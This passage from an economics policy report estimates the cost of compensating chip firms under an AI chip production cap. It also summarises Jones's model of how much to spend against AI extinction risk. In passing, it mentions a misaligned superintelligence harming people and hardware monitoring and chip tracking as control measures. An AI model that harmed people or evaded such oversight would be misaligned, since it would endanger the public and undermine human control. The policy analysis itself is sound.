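An international fund could transfer the compensation between countries, much as the ozone treaty's fund paid for factory closures. Contributions of $169 billion a year would be about 0.14 percent of world GDP. But many governments might leave others to pay. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, found that the United States and Europe pay for nearly all of the world's defense against asteroids, although every country benefits.

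The fund would also need to decide which losses the cap had caused. Memory prices may fall by 2028 anyway, and South Korea would have a strong incentive to blame the cap for the whole fall. Paying only for losses that inspectors could count, such as idle HBM lines and canceled machine orders, would make the fund hard to cheat but leave most of South Korea's loss uncompensated.

### Buying empty data centers

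Ramzanali proposes that American public bodies buy data centers cheaply if an AI crash bankrupts the centers' owners. National laboratories could run them as a public cloud for researchers. Ramzanali warns that public bids could push up the data centers' prices, and wants any company that receives relief to give the public something in return, such as shares.

The plan fits a training pause better than a production cap. After a pause, bankrupt companies might sell buildings full of working chips. Under a cap, those chips would be valuable and their owners would probably keep them, so the government would mostly be offered empty buildings, which couldn't run a public cloud.

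In a bankruptcy, lenders are usually paid before shareholders, so the purchase price would mostly go to private credit funds and bondholders. If governments paid 30 cents on the dollar for buildings that had cost $100 billion, those lenders would receive $30 billion. Chip companies and the Asian economies would get nothing. Lenders could also refuse reasonable private offers while waiting for a better one from governments.

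Ramzanali proposes helping workers directly, with higher, longer-lasting unemployment benefits and a public program to hire people with digital skills. These measures would reach Americans who lost their jobs, but most of the people who make AI chips and servers live in Asia.

### Giving notice instead of money

A slow phase-in gives owners time to recover their investment at no cost to the public budget. If TSMC's machines are evenly spread in age across their five-year accounting life and the company buys no more, two years' notice reduces their unrecovered cost by 64 percent and three years' notice by 84 percent.

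A two-year notice period before the cap would lead to a larger stock of AI chips. If output grows by 50 percent a year, factories would make 3.75 times this year's output during those two years, compared with twice under an immediate freeze. They might make even more, because customers would stockpile chips and TSMC would run its lines at full capacity. ASML would benefit least from the delay, because its orders would fall first.

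### Three ways to calculate the bill

The most obvious basis for compensation is the profit that companies lose each year. The next table compares profits under a cap with today's, with chip prices held constant. For Nvidia, it uses the latest margins and tax rate. For the others, it assumes that 70 percent of lost HBM sales and half of ASML's lost sales would have been profit, and applies tax rates of 17 percent in Taiwan, 25 percent in South Korea and 15 percent in the Netherlands to lost profit.

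| Profit lost per year, after tax | Halving | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $136bn | $261bn |
| TSMC | $20bn | $40bn |
| SK Hynix and Samsung, HBM only | $18bn | $37bn |
| ASML | $7bn | $8bn |
| Total | $181bn | $346bn |

A freeze would cost only about $5 billion a year on this basis, all of it at ASML. But Nvidia's forecast for next fiscal year is 75 percent above this fiscal year's total, which implies sales about 60 percent above the latest annual rate. Measured against that forecast, a freeze would cost Nvidia alone about $160 billion in the first year. Any government negotiating the payment would have to decide whether to compensate companies for growth that hadn't happened yet.

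Paying for lost company value would cost much more. If investors require a 10 percent return and expect 5 percent growth, the earlier valuation formula gives a value of 20 times yearly profit. The $346 billion of yearly profit from AI would then be worth $6.9 trillion. A permanent ban would wipe out all of that value, while a permanent freeze would cut it in half, because ending growth lowers the multiple to 10.

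The cheapest basis for compensation is what companies have spent on equipment and not yet recovered, plus support for workers. If TSMC's capital expenditure over the past five years is written off evenly, about $56 billion from 2026 and another $56 billion from earlier years remains unrecovered. If half of the 2026 amount and 30 percent of the earlier amount was for AI chips, a ban would strand about $45 billion. The estimate includes the same amount for memory makers, ASML and their suppliers, which is a guess. It also includes $60,000 a year per worker for two years, for 300,000 workers after a ban, 150,000 after a halving and 30,000 after a freeze.

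| Basis for payment | Freeze | Halving | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company value, paid once | $3.5tn | $5.3tn | $6.9tn |
| Profit lost, paid every year | $5bn | $181bn | $346bn |
| Unrecovered capital and wages, paid once | $60bn | $90bn | $125bn |

Compensating for the company value lost under a ban would cost about 55 times as much as compensating for capital and wages. The three costs overlap, so they can't be added.

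All three estimates leave out cloud companies. The five largest will spend roughly $280 billion on buildings in 2026. If half of those buildings had no chips when a ban began, covering their full cost would add $140 billion. The lowest estimate also leaves out most of the $390 billion that Nvidia has promised its suppliers. If governments paid Nvidia to honor those contracts, the money would go to many of the suppliers whose equipment the governments were already paying for.

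Higher chip prices could greatly reduce the compensation needed. If halving chip production doubled prices and Nvidia held the permits, Nvidia would have no loss to compensate.

### Objections to paying

Full compensation can lead companies to make the investments that a cap is meant to prevent. Suppose a $20 billion factory would earn $26 billion in today's money, but there is a 30 percent chance that a cap will make it worthless. Its expected income is $18.2 billion, less than the factory costs, so a careful company wouldn't build it. If the government promises to refund the $20 billion after a cap, the expected income rises to $24.2 billion and the company builds it. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro made this argument about land in 1984.

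A cutoff date would solve most of the problem. If governments announced that they would compensate companies only for equipment installed before a certain day, a company that built more afterwards would do so at its own risk. But the date would have to come as a surprise, and companies might expect governments to pay for later equipment anyway if enough companies ignored the cutoff.

Many people would also object to paying companies that made dangerous AI possible and profited from it. This objection is strongest against paying for lost company value, because share prices partly reflect investors' hopes for the technology a treaty would forbid. It is weaker against paying workers or covering the cost of machines that TSMC bought legally. Many of today's shareholders, such as South Korea's public pension fund, also had little to do with the companies' past decisions.

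There is also a practical argument for compensation, because companies that expect nothing will probably spend more on fighting a cap, and a delay could cost the public more than the payment. The amount needed to change their minds is unknown. Nvidia might oppose a ban even if governments covered all its unrecovered costs, because it would still lose $261 billion a year.

No government can fully bind its successors. A future US Congress could stop the yearly payments, so companies would want all their money at the start. But then a later government might lift the cap, and the companies could keep the money and sell AI chips again. Governments could put the money in an independent account and release part of it each year after an inspection. They could also require owners to dismantle equipment, as China had to do with its production lines for ozone-depleting gases. Free quotas would help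 the cap last, because companies that earn scarcity rents would lobby to keep it.

Paying companies inside the cap would not stop producers outside it from gaining from higher prices. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes to deny chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement and to halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track. It argues that frontier AI chips can't be made in secret today because the factories are too large and complex. This addresses hidden factories well, but a factory operating openly in a country that refused to join could keep using the machines it already had. A training pause would help by lowering the prices such a factory could charge.

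### What would it be worth paying?

Jones estimates how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, counting only people alive today. US agencies commonly value one life at $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

That figure is what people would pay to remove the risk completely, and spending may remove only part of it. Jones therefore derives a rule for the share of income, s, that people should spend:

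s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured as a multiple of yearly consumption, about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

The full model allows effectiveness to change as spending rises. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, money can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. That share falls to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk can be eliminated, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

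Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

By that standard, even the largest bill, $6.9 trillion, looks affordable. Paid over ten years, it would take about 2.2 percent of US GDP a year, well below Jones's average. But Jones measures consumption that society gives up, whereas compensation mostly moves money from taxpayers to shareholders. Although the higher taxes would do some damage, the transfer itself isn't lost to society.

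The real cost of a cap is the value of the lost chips minus what it would have cost to make them. If demand has an elasticity of 1, buyers would have paid about $298 billion a year for the chips that a halving removes. After subtracting production costs, the loss is roughly $250 billion to $300 billion a year, or up to $3 trillion over ten years at today's level of demand. Jones uses a value of $7.5 million for a life ten years from now. At that value, a halving would be worth its cost to the roughly 340 million Americans alone if it lowered their risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points.

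It is unclear whether a halving would achieve that. Jones models safety spending in general and does not estimate how much a chip cap would reduce the risk. The model also assumes that AI will be developed anyway. In earlier work, Jones found that people might accept quite large risks if AI helped them live longer, so a cap that delayed medical progress could lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

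Jones's critics mostly question whether the inputs suit this kind of risk. Chevalier compares the result with U.S. spending on asteroid defense, which was less than $2 billion between 2015 and 2024. Allowing for the chance of an impact and the progress made, Chevalier calculates that this spending implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's figure. At that value, halving chip production would have to lower the risk by about 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the total risk in Jones's main case.

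People may value survival more than low spending implies. Chevalier suggests that voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that one country's spending protects everyone else. Poorer countries might take more risks with AI if the United States limited its own development.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that society can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI. A chip cap is a good example because it reduces risk only by limiting development. Lashkari also points out that surveys of AI researchers may give biased estimates of the risk. For comparison, the paper puts US spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

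*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to help or harm them. A lower probability of harm would reduce the amount worth spending. In Jones's model, that amount is zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and everything else is unchanged.

The money could also do good elsewhere. *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that effective health charities save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. This is a strong argument about where a donor's next dollar should go, but a weaker one about $300 billion a year, because charities would run out of such cheap opportunities long before spending it all.

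### Does waiting raise the price?

Nvidia's supply commitments more than tripled in about six months of 2026. If its sales grow as planned and its margins hold, the yearly profit it would lose under a ban will rise from $261 billion to about $417 billion next fiscal year. TSMC is building nearly 20 factories, and each one it finishes adds to the capital it could ask governments to cover.

Barnett gives several reasons why restraint could become harder as well as more expensive. Companies are investing heavily on the assumption that AI will keep improving. People may come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. Barnett thinks that governments could still reverse some of these trends, such as the companies' political influence, but that new training methods would be almost impossible to take back.

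Governments would also get less for their money as AI methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, developers would need only half as many chips for the same result after about eight months. Inspectors would then have to watch smaller groups of chips, and a cap that might have worked in 2027 could be too loose by 2029.

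Barnett doesn't estimate compensation. Its cost could fall, since memory prices may drop as new factories open, and a crash in AI shares would make both companies and data centers much cheaper to buy. Germany paid its hard-coal plants little, partly because many were no longer very profitable. A government that expected a crash might save money by waiting, but it would accept whatever risk AI posed in the meantime.

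Governments have options between paying compensation now and doing nothing. Barnett recommends tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost the five largest cloud companies roughly $1 billion to $11 billion in 2027. Barnett favors acting early because nobody knows how to recognize when restraint stops being possible.

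Governments could also settle the compensation rules before deciding on a cap. They could promise to cover the unrecovered cost of equipment that TSMC and the memory makers own today, but not of anything those companies buy later. The compensation governments might owe would then shrink each year as the companies wrote off their older machines, even if the industry kept growing.
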